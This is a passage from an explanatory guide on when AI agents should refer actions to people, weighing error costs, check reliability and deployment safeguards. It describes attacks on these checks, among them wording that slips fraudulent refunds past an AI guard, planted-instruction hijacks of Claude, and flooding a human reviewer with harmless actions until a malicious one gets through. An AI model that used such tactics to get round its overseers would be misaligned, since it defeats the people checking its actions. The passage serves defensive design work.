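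In the cost rule, r should therefore be the share of harmful cases that a new check catches and the existing ones miss. The organisation can measure it by running all its checks on the same set of known dangerous cases. It also has to decide how to count a verdict that refers the case to a person. Yang found that counting referrals as successes reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of a judge that often referred cases. Such a judge adds safety only if a person handles its referrals carefully.

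### When the probabilities are unknown

An organisation rarely knows p when harm is rare. If its agent has run 1,000 commands without a dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the figure in the server example. People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a model simulated three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 of 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

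An agent's own confidence is no substitute for these measures. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments, and found them overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. The models also had different thresholds for acting. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, Qwen3.5-9B tended to act on it above about 56%, and GPT-5-nano only above about 91%. An organisation that swaps one model for another could therefore unintentionally change how often its agent asks for help.

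Telling a model how much worse an error is than asking helps if the model also reasons about it. When GPT-5-mini was told that an error was four times as bad as asking, and was given more room to reason, its share of correct decisions about whether to ask rose from 65% to 87%. Training a model to do the calculation raised the share to almost 100%, but that model was given its likely accuracy each time. Without this figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the calculation, so the organisation's effort is better spent measuring error rates.

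*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when probabilities are estimated with errors, the single threshold in Chow's rule no longer gives the best result, and a separate threshold for each class does better. The retailer could set different thresholds for refunds, address changes and discount codes.

The break-even point is often enough to decide whether to use a check. In the refund example, the check is worth running if more than about one refund in 6,400 is harmful. A retailer that knows its rate is between one in 100 and one in 1,000 doesn't need a better estimate, because that whole range is above the break-even point.

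Error costs may also be unknown, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as the usual situation. An organisation can then set a limit on referrals or errors instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that minimise errors for a fixed share of referrals, or minimise referrals for a fixed error rate. If the clinic's nurses can read 40 answers a day with care, the software can send them the 40 most doubtful. The paper also separates doubtful cases from unfamiliar ones, which a model may misjudge with full confidence. The clinic should therefore refer questions unlike any in its tests, even when the evaluator reports high confidence in the answer.

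### Losses too large to average

The rule treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 as a cost of $50. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss. For a small company like PocketOS, losing its live database could have ended the business, and no number of successful commands would make up for that.

Small risks also accumulate. In the server example, the classifier lets through 11% of dangerous commands, which is about one in every 9,000 commands overall. Over 1,000 commands, the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 10%. Over 10,000, it is about two in three. If the organisation couldn't survive such a loss, it should decide how much risk it will accept over a year and use that to calculate how much risk each command may carry.

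*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action would exceed a spending limit, or, however confident the agent is, if the action is irreversible. Like IMDA's advice on irreversible actions, this rule works better with a short list of actions whose damage the organisation could neither repair nor withstand.

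Reducing L can be worth more than raising r. Suppose a backup that the agent can't reach cuts the loss from a dangerous command from $50,000 to $5,000. Even with the classifier in place, this saves about $5 per command, 17 times as much as approval by a person who performs like the testers. The backup also helps when nobody thought to write a rule against the dangerous command.

### Attackers who adapt

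The rule assumes that p and r stay the same from case to case, but an attacker changes both. If a fraudster finds wording that gets an $80 refund past the retailer's guard, the guard's 80% catch rate no longer applies to that person. Repeating the request 500 times would cost the retailer $40,000. A limit of $1,000 in refunds per hour would contain the loss whatever wording the fraudster used, and it doesn't require an estimate of p.

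Test results against attacks need caution for the same reason. Yang's test cases didn't adapt to the checks, and Yang warns against relying on the checks to stop an attacker who targets the cases they all miss. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newer models with planted instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. But the company that ran the test had tuned those attacks against an older Claude model, so the result may not hold against someone who studies the current system.

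Attackers can also lower a human reviewer's reliability, r, by sending more work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th request. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. The rate at which real reviewers tire is unknown, so these numbers only illustrate how a referral can make the reviewer less reliable on later requests, besides taking a minute of their time.

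### Measures for each deployment

In all four deployments, limits on what the system can access come first. They reduce the possible loss in every case, cost almost nothing per case, and are unlikely to fail on the same cases as a model that reads text. The choice of other measures depends on how much harm a single error causes and how many cases a person can examine properly.

| Deployment | Measures | Reason | Main cost | Sign that the set should change |
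|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's assistant | Record tool limited to the logged-in patient; check on every answer and record request; failing answers and all personal advice go to a nurse | Wrong advice and disclosures are hard to undo, and few answers fail | Nurses' time and slower replies | Nurses find dangerous errors in a sample of answers that passed, or clinicians prefer the rewrites in a blind comparison |
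| Retailer's support assistant | Caps on each refund and on the hourly total; guard on every refund; unchecked lookups of the shopper's own orders; supervisor for large refunds; self-repair or a retry for faulty text | Checking a refund costs far less than it saves, and caps contain repeated fraud | Legitimate refunds that the guard stops | Refunds to one account jump, or the guard stops more than about one legitimate refund in six |
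| Bulk text service | Quick evaluator on every label; fuller check on the least confident; random sample of the rest; old labels kept | One wrong label costs less than most checks | Wrong labels that remain | The sample reveals a consistent error, or someone starts using the labels for costlier decisions |
| Agent that maintains cloud servers | Narrow keys; fixed rules and a classifier on every change; trial runs; backups out of reach; a second engineer for a short list of high-loss actions | One command can cost more than years of checks, and rules and classifiers tend to miss different cases | Setting up keys and rules, and delays to urgent repairs | Engineers approve planted test requests, or the agent gains a new permission |
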